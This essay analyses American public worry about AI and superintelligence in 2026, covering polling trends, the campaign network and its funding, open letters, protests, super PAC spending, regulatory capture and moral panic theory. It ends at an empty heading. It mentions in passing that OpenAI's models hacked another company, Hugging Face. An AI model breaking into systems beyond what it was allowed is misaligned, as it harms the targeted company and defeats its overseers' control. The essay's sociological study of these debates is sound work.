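Views of AI had soured well before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. In Pew's November 2021 survey, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. By June 2026, the ratio was above five to one. Pew described AI a little differently in 2021 but reports the answers as one trend. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years, then cooled in a May survey.

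It is harder to say whether the incident sped up the decline. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought so at 63 per cent in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71 per cent in May, from an Economist/YouGov poll, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in September. These differences are better explained by the three organisations' different methods than by Americans calming down after an AI system broke into a company. Pew, for instance, offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16 per cent chose it.

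Comparing polls by the same pollster is safer, but the results conflict. Quinnipiac found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September, going from 55 to 53 per cent. Pew's survey of 5,273 adults on 12–18 October found that a larger share than before thought AI was moving too fast (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on an Economist poll from 18–21 September, also found growing concern. Perhaps the news made people more anxious about AI in general without changing what they expected from it at home or at work.

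Even a clear rise would be difficult to attribute to one incident. Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown that autumn, President Trump was arguing against one, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. People interviewed in late September had heard about all of this at once.

### Party and age

The size of the gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks very serious, against 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. However, AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted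 the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

Democrats used to be less suspicious of AI than Republicans. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56 per cent of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45 per cent of Republicans. With its June 2026 figures, Pew reported that Democrats were now the more worried party. A Republican president took office between those dates. He opposed slowing AI down and often appeared with the heads of AI companies.

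The reversal between the parties suggests that the fear has social as well as technological causes. Republicans and Democrats have access to the same models and read about the same incidents, so improvements in AI can explain why both became warier but not why they swapped positions. Party loyalty probably explains part of the swap. A Democrat could object that it was rational to trust AI less once a government they distrusted was in charge of it, but that would still be a judgement more about politicians than about AI.

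Young adults use AI more than older people do, yet AP-NORC found more concern about its pace among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. The cooling Gallup recorded was also most pronounced among young adults, who had become more sceptical about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. CBS News (2026), which surveyed 2,064 adults in May, found that most people of all ages expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Young people were somewhat less likely to expect this than older people, and CBS suggested that familiarity with AI might explain the difference. Otherwise, familiarity doesn't seem to reduce worry much. In the Rutgers survey, 48 per cent of people who used AI every day were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans.

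### What drives the demand for regulation

Quinnipiac's figures suggest that most supporters of AI regulation are not motivated by a strong fear of extinction. While 86 per cent of adults supported independent safety standards, only 38 per cent were very concerned about human survival. At least 48 per cent of adults therefore supported the standards without being very concerned, which is more than half of the supporters. Many of them were somewhat concerned, so survival may still have been one of their reasons.

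Worry about jobs, rather than fear of superintelligence, may explain why people want AI restricted. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 per cent of respondents expected advances in AI to reduce job opportunities. In the same month, CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,500 adults and found that more wanted government policy to restrict the use of AI than to promote it. People who expected job losses were more likely to favour restriction. This correlation would be expected if worry about work drives the demand for restriction, but both opinions might come from a general distrust of technology companies.

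In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm. Only about half said the same about technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Human control is the priority closest to the campaigners' argument about superintelligence, but the phrase is broad enough to cover other concerns, such as a nurse's objection to software deciding which patients to see first.

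Park reports that the shares of Americans who expect AI to have a negative effect on the environment and on school education over the next 20 years have risen sharply, with young adults driving both increases. The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed also had mixed motives. Theusch, the truck driver, mentioned *The Terminator*, but his first concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, used AI to create assignments and help with tests, and wanted regulation to protect children and privacy.

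Fear of extinction is therefore one of several reasons people support regulation, and probably not the main one for most. This gives public support a broader basis than the campaigners' argument, but makes it less certain to extend to their proposals. A voter who wants regulation to save jobs might be satisfied by retraining and limits on automation, neither of which would stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

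### The distraction claim

Some critics think that talk of extinction draws concern away from the damage AI already causes, such as biased decisions, invasion of privacy and misinformation. A *Nature* editorial made this distraction claim in June 2023, soon after prominent researchers had signed the statement on extinction, and the claim has supporters with quite different politics. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's market-liberal Free Democrats, holds that panic about existential risk distracts from algorithmic bias and data privacy. Its paper *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* attributes much of the panic to wealthy donors.

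AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that campaigns for accountability in automated systems, makes a more careful version of the diversion argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks deserve attention. They object to the way some advocates multiply the probability of extinction by the value of all the people who might otherwise live. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing an almost unlimited future then outweighs any present injustice. On this account, the diversion happens among funders and policymakers who accept the calculation, even if the wider public has never heard of it.

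The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned participants were about each kind of risk.

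The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which should have fallen if the distraction claim were true of the public. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. The result counts against the "finite pool of worry" that Agar and Vilaça borrowed from psychology, at least over the few minutes that an experiment lasts.

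Reading headlines in a survey is a weak substitute for following three years of news, and a single sitting would not reveal a slow shift in attention. Survey respondents can also say they are very worried about everything, but parliamentary committees and foundations have to choose because their hearings and budgets are limited. Legislators might therefore neglect biased hiring software in favour of superintelligence even if no voter wanted them to. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't rule out this possibility, which is the version of the claim that Müller and Spielkamp care about most. Testing it would require comparing what legislators and funders did before and after extinction became a political subject.

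### Whether frightening messages win support for a policy

A campaign for a ban must persuade people to support the ban as well as make them worry about extinction, but there is little experimental evidence that fear increases support. A March 2020 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, which used pictures of film villains, came close to testing this because its measure of support for AI included a question about banning it, but the effects were small.

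Research on automation gives campaigners some reason to doubt that warnings will change people's policy views. In three experiments described in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about automation's current and likely future effects on employment. Zhang reported that the information convinced workers that automation threatened American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Warnings about extinction may work differently, because a ban on superintelligence addresses the threat directly, whereas a worker who fears automation has to reason through several more steps to reach a view on trade policy. An experiment that showed people a warning about extinction and then described an actual bill, with its penalties and costs, would be a better test of whether such warnings affect support for a ban.

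## Who makes the demands and what they stand to gain

Public worry alone rarely produces legislation. Most Americans are at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten human survival, but very few voters treat it as a top issue. The economist Mancur Olson described the difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a ban on superintelligence would protect everybody, it would also protect people who hadn't campaigned for it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. In the 1970s, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that grievances are common in every society, and that movements grow where somebody has the money, staff and contacts to organise them. A small network concerned with superintelligence began gathering these resources in about 2000.

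### The network and its money

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, helped set up the Singularity Institute in 2000. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was for years one of very few organisations working on the risks of superintelligence. More money came in the 2010s from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them give great weight to people who might live in the future, so they treat AI as a high priority. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that distributes much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the field hundreds of millions of dollars.

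Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace it through web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a like-minded group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, decides to work on the risks of AI, and takes a job building language models while reading safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX sped up the community's growth in 2022 through a large grant programme, the Future Fund. FTX soon went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community survived, with members in companies, universities and policy organisations.

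The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* with a critical purpose. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors' view that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. This critical purpose casts little doubt on the study's description of forums and grants, which the community itself discusses openly.

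O'Sullivan goes further in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that the idea spreads because a rich movement gave it money and access to power, not because experts broadly agree that it is urgent. The movement does have this access, and O'Sullivan quotes Jason Matheny, a former head of a US intelligence research agency, on how effective altruists can "pick low-hanging fruit within government positions". But their funding is not a reason to doubt the risk, just as their paying for huge numbers of mosquito nets is not a reason to doubt that malaria kills people. A better criticism is that too few outsiders check the research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual world left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

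Four groups now do much of the public campaigning. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It is the richest, largely because Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency in 2021 that was then worth about $665 million. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit under Dan Hendrycks, does technical research as well as campaigning. ControlAI concentrates on legislators. On the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, its chief executive made much the same demand in a *Time* article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, relies on volunteers and holds street protests.

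### How an open letter works

An open letter turns scattered private opinions into an event that journalists can report. A few people write the text, approach well-known figures one at a time, and publish once the list of names is impressive enough. The signatories then tend to draw attention away from the drafters. In its press release of 18 November, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing a statement against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) acknowledged in the group's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the group had led the effort. It had made little effort to hide this, since the contact addresses on the statement's website are its own, but people who read only the list of signatories won't learn who organised the statement.

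Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The phrase leaves open whether the regulation was too strict or too weak, so people with nearly opposite complaints can sign. An accelerationist, who wants AI built as fast as possible, can take it to mean that Anthropic wants too many rules. The Center for AI Safety complains that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signatories include Tegmark; Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc; and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who has spent years attacking the ideas behind much of the AI safety field.

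When respectable people sign a letter about a worry, it becomes less risky for others to admit that they share it. The signatories also learn who agrees with them. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed a letter in July 2026 and commented that it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. An engineer who privately favours a slowdown may say nothing until they know that a thousand colleagues agree.

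Campaigners can also use a missing signature. The Future of Life Institute made endorsement of its own October 2025 statement an indicator in its assessment of AI companies, so a chief executive who ignored the statement appeared in the assessment as a non-signatory.

### Four statements compared

| Statement | Organiser | What signatories asked for | AI company leaders who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
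| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Elon Musk, who was setting up xAI |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | The head of z.AI, a Chinese company, but no leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
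| November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Rejection of Anthropic's claim to be a safe company and of its "attempt to amass power" | Leaders of smaller companies, including a co-founder of Hugging Face |

The pause letter of March 2023 asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major company paused. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe how the letter angered researchers working on bias, labour and other present harms, who thought it gave speculative dangers too much attention. The threshold would have affected OpenAI first, and Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, had registered xAI as a company only weeks before. A new competitor has an obvious interest in a pause for the leader, although this can't explain why thousands of academics signed.

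Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that committed its signatories to nothing a journalist could later check. Because it proposed no remedy, the people building the most capable systems could sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four leaders of Anthropic among the signatories, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

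The October 2025 statement renewed the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence and set two conditions for lifting it, scientific consensus and public support. Scientists could sign because of the first condition and populists because of the second. The signatories ranged from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. Most company leaders did not sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted only 15 current staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories.

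Far more employees signed a milder text nine months later. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. That disclosure must account for some of the increase from 15 employees to 1,134. The softer request and the employers' approval probably account for much of the rest. Even so, 267 signatories kept their names off the public list.

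In May 2023, companies and their critics had jointly signed a one-sentence warning about a danger. In the statement of November 2026, critics who disagree about that danger joined in opposing one company, Anthropic. The heads of all four campaign groups signed, alongside Nobel laureates, novelists and open-source entrepreneurs. The organisers published it a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and by the following week it had more than 1,000 signatories. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion, a record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

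### Protest and violence

Street protest is small by comparison. PauseAI's demonstrations have usually drawn dozens or hundreds of people, and a few activists have tried more drastic tactics. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that lasted about a month, and Michaël Trazzi fasted for a shorter time outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if its competitors did, but the company didn't make the pledge. The demand was modest for a hunger strike, and shrewd, because an executive who blames competition for the company's pace ought to find it easy to accept.

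Some protests at AI companies are about issues other than superintelligence, so counting them all as fear of extinction would overestimate the movement. In July 2026, activists protested against OpenAI's work with the Department of Defense by leaving body bags outside its headquarters, with a banner naming children killed when a US bomb hit an Iranian school (Dellinger, 2026, *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ*). In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before the authorities removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

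Violence has been rare. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and police arrested a man from Texas. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported in June that detectives were also looking for a woman who might have helped. New details about the accused man's mental health emerged at his court appearance in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The case alone can't show whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely.

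The organised movement has treated violence as a threat to its cause. PauseAI requires its protesters to stay peaceful. In November 2025 Stop AI, a smaller group whose members have blockaded company offices, announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had warned the police and AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI had moral reasons to act as it did, but also practical ones, since a movement that wants new criminal laws can't easily defend people who break the law.

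### Lobbying and elections

The best-funded opponents of strict regulation have put their money into elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors.

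The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, but AI money also pays for much of its work, so the contest was partly between AI companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei gave the network $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of Anthropic's money went to elections.

Their biggest fight was over a seat in Congress. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores lost despite Public First's higher spending, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

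Many of the advertisements appealed to party loyalty. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". A voter who chose a candidate because of such an advertisement would not have been expressing an opinion on AI.

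By the autumn, the networks had become cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, an arrangement that a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. The group's largest effort in a competitive general election race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. Her Democratic opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

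The defeats are weak evidence that voters want strict rules for superintelligence. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, including those Public First supported, and data centres were a more familiar grievance than superintelligence. But lobbying also takes place between elections, in meetings that far fewer people see, and we can't judge from the November losses how well that lobbying works.

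### The argument from interest

Many critics think AI companies profit from the fear they help to spread. A warning that a product might overpower humanity can also advertise it to investors, because it implies that the product is very powerful. O'Sullivan adds that executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology make themselves seem like the only people responsible enough to handle it. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, extends the charge to research institutes close to the companies, arguing that the institutes' work on AI hazards helps the industry spread speculation about what AI will do.

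A second version concerns regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit, which economists now call regulatory capture. A company worth a trillion dollars can afford licences, audits and safety teams, while a start-up with 12 employees may not survive the expense. Europe's data protection law offers some support for this argument. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers. They tended to drop the smaller ones, so the market became more concentrated, even though privacy campaigners had wanted the law.

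Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 how sincere and self-interested people can want the same rule. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists sincerely made the case against drink, so the bootleggers didn't have to invent one. In AI policy, a campaigner who believes extinction is likely might be the Baptist and a large company the bootlegger.

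The two versions can conflict. O'Sullivan includes "minimal regulation" among the things the role of humanity's guardian requires, whereas in the regulatory version, companies use fear to obtain rules. If supporting a law and opposing it both count as proof of self-interest, no evidence could count against the argument. A fairer test is to ask whom each rule would have burdened. A company using regulation against competitors should support rules that burden small firms and be less enthusiastic about rules that apply only to very large ones.

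### What the companies supported and opposed

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models. An established company might want such a rule. Yet *Time* reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk.

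California provides a better test because a 2024 safety bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although it would have spared most of their smaller competitors. Their opposition is consistent with wanting to avoid costs, not with a plan to burden start-ups with regulation. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one that limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators adopted some of them, it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed a milder California law that required large developers to publish their safety plans. Anthropic already published such plans, so the law added little to its costs while imposing similar duties on competitors.

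Amodei has since gone further. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in September that he stood apart from the rest of the industry in calling for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced models before release. Earlier in the year he had said at Davos that AI was progressing too fast, and had called for regulation to force industry leaders to slow down. But in February his company, Anthropic, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and the Center for AI Safety made this one of three charges against it in November. According to Constantin, the Center also accused Anthropic of warning the public about AI that improves itself while presenting the same work to investors as a core advantage, which is the clearest example of a warning that may also promote the company giving it.

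Anthropic gave up a unilateral promise and asked for a rule that applied to everyone. A company that thought a race was dangerous but didn't want to stop alone would do much the same, and so would one that wanted credit for caution without making sacrifices. How the company acts when a binding rule is close to passing could help distinguish these motives, but the record in California is mixed.

Other companies have also retreated from their safety pledges, a trend described in a Future of Life Institute report that Axios covered in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Reviewers in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. The companies seem to have responded more to commercial and government customers than to their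 own warnings.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued that anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry deliberately caused the change. Showing that a regulation benefits an industry is not enough. Hardly any claim about superintelligence policy meets this standard, partly because so few binding rules exist. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists, who most often described companies influencing which subjects reached the agenda. The specialists worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that gave too much weight to some goals. The concern about misplaced emphasis fits the critics' suspicions about extinction, but it would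 be strange for a campaign of fear to aim for an absence of rules.

Warnings can also be used against the companies that make them, so a company that only wanted to impress investors would have been safer promising faster software. In August 2026, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to demand that they pause AI development, and quoted their own safety pledges. He wrote that the Senate would act if they didn't (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*).

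### Interests among the critics

People who dismiss the warnings can have money at stake too. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm whose large investments in AI could lose value under strict rules. Mistral, a French company that gives away the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model), came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. It told Axios that the index penalised open models, and that a handful of companies deciding in secret what is safe was itself a risk. Mistral's business depends on open models, but its argument about concentrated power is reasonable, and many people with no financial stake also make it.

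Academic critics compete for grants, students and attention. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers who study present harms see the safety camp as better funded and better organised, and accuse it of diverting regulators and donors, while some in that camp deny that the imbalance exists. O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, complains that young researchers move towards superintelligence because the funding is there. He may well be right, but his own field is one of those that lose out when they do.

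Campaigners also have interests, since an organisation that exists to prevent extinction would struggle to raise money if people stopped worrying about extinction. Some have ties to the industry too. Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Hendrycks co-founded an AI security company, and gave up his stake in 2024 after critics argued that he stood to gain from a safety bill his organisation was sponsoring. Some signatories of the November statement also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's.

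Almost everyone who makes claims about superintelligence has an interest in the matter. That is a reason to check their evidence more carefully, but it isn't enough to discredit what they say. Checking is particularly important when they ask to be trusted about something that others can't inspect, such as an unreleased model.

### Warnings that cost the person who gives them

Many people who warn of extinction have little to gain commercially. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. Most of the academics who signed the October 2025 statement would not profit if governments banned superintelligence. They might gain standing, because predicting extinction brings more invitations, but they also risk looking foolish to their colleagues.

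Resignations are better evidence of sincerity because people who resign can lose money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. In February 2026, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, saying that his team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026)). Jacob Coxon followed in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026)). Former employees can build careers as critics, but few such careers pay as well as the jobs they left.

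The employees who endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill went further than those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", because the bill would halt advanced development at their own companies. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying of the gamble on superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Endorsing the bill was a smaller sacrifice than resigning, since the employees kept their salaries and the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. But they put their names to a demand that their employers had not made, and that would have stopped the work they were paid for if it had succeeded.

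## Moral panic and the spread of alarm

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused the company and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported the next day that Coxon's post had over 110 million views and that an online panic had erupted. Neither man's warning was very new. Geoffrey Hinton had already put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and researchers had been leaving AI companies with similar warnings for years. Sociologists have several theories about why a familiar warning can suddenly alarm a whole country, some of which imply that the alarm is excessive.

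### Cohen's model of moral panic

The best-known account of moral panic comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which studied the reaction to fights between two groups of British teenagers, the mods and the rockers, in seaside towns in the mid-1960s. At Clacton over Easter 1964, some of them threw stones, broke windows and wrecked a few beach huts. National newspapers described something like an invasion, but Cohen compared their reports with local evidence and found that the damage was slight. In a moral panic, as Cohen used the term, people come to see a condition, an episode or a group as a threat to their society's values, and their reaction exceeds the harm. The people they blame become "folk devils". The table compares both cases with the typical sequence Cohen described.

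| Stage | Mods and rockers | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to society's values emerges | Vandalism at Clacton | OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face; Coxon resigns |
| The media present it in a simplified, stereotyped way | Headlines about a day of terror | NBC's *Today* opens with "Doomsday warning!" |
| Editors, clergy and politicians take a stand | MPs and magistrates denounce the teenagers | Senator Sanders calls senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" |
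| Recognised experts offer diagnoses and solutions | Commentators explain what is wrong with young people | AI researchers estimate the chance of extinction and call for a slowdown |
| Authorities find ways of coping | Heavier policing and a new law on malicious damage | Bills in London and Washington; a voluntary accord at the White House |
| The threat disappears, goes underground or gets worse | Interest fades within a few years | Not yet known |

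The *Today* quotation comes from Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a column that mocked the coverage.

The events of 2026 include most of the stages, but in a different order. In Cohen's account, experts arrive late to interpret what other people have done, whereas AI researchers started the September alarm themselves. Some of the remedies also came before the alarm. Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September, and it was already the 9th in London when Coxon posted, so the reaction to Coxon can't have produced the bill.

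The stages also fit events that aren't moral panics. In a cholera outbreak, a threat emerges, newspapers simplify it, politicians make speeches, doctors give advice, the authorities act, and the disease then fades or spreads. This would be a moral panic only if the reaction was out of proportion, which the sequence alone can't show.

### Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria

In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five features for recognising a moral panic: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. Garland, in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, calls their book the standard text.

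Alarm about superintelligence clearly meets the criterion of concern, since most Americans say they are at least somewhat worried about human survival. There is also hostility, but its targets are unusual. Cohen's folk devils were teenagers who had little chance to answer back, whereas the November 2026 statement against Anthropic, the protests and the firebomb at Sam Altman's home were all aimed at rich companies or their leaders, who can buy election advertisements and easily get on the news.

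*Morální panika a její kritici* (Slačálek, 2018) discusses Sheldon Ungar as one of the main critics of the moral panic concept. Ungar argued in 2001 that the theory is a poor fit for cases such as nuclear and chemical accidents. After an accident at a plant, the public tends to blame the officials and companies in charge, whereas in a classic moral panic people of that rank would lead the condemnation.

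The alarm did not meet the criterion of consensus, at least in the country as a whole. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" within a week of Coxon's resignation. Decoding Fox News, a newsletter critical of the channel, drew on 20 hours of its output and reported that its hosts spent the following week defending the AI industry (*Fox News*, 2026). Specialists disagreed as well. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) took the risk of AI-caused disasters seriously but thought complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow for a panic within one segment of society, and staff at the leading AI companies might be such a segment, but Lambert wasn't sure that most of them shared Coxon's views.

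Researchers can't judge whether the alarm about superintelligence is disproportionate without an agreed estimate of the danger, and there isn't one. Cohen, by contrast, could measure damage by counting broken windows. But researchers can still check particular claims. Goode later defended the concept of moral panic with the example of LSD in the 1960s, when the reaction included sensational anecdotes and bogus claims. Similarly, a false story about what an AI system did would be evidence of exaggeration, even if the overall danger remained uncertain.

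The criterion of volatility is partly met. Public attention rose within hours, and *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), put the thread at 169 million views by 13 September. Views on X count how often the site displays a post, so fewer people than that read it. But concern about AI in general had already been growing for years, which is not how a panic usually develops. Moral panics also tend to subside quickly. Campaigners were still collecting signatures in November and the White House was still setting deadlines in December, but three months is too short to tell whether the alarm will last.

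The word "moral" is also a difficulty, because someone who thinks a superintelligence will kill them is afraid of dying rather than of declining standards. An overview of moral panic theory by EBSCO, a research database company, excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they caused great anxiety without threatening a specific social value. Other fears about AI fit the concept better, such as the fear that students will stop thinking for themselves.

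### A panic fed by the industry

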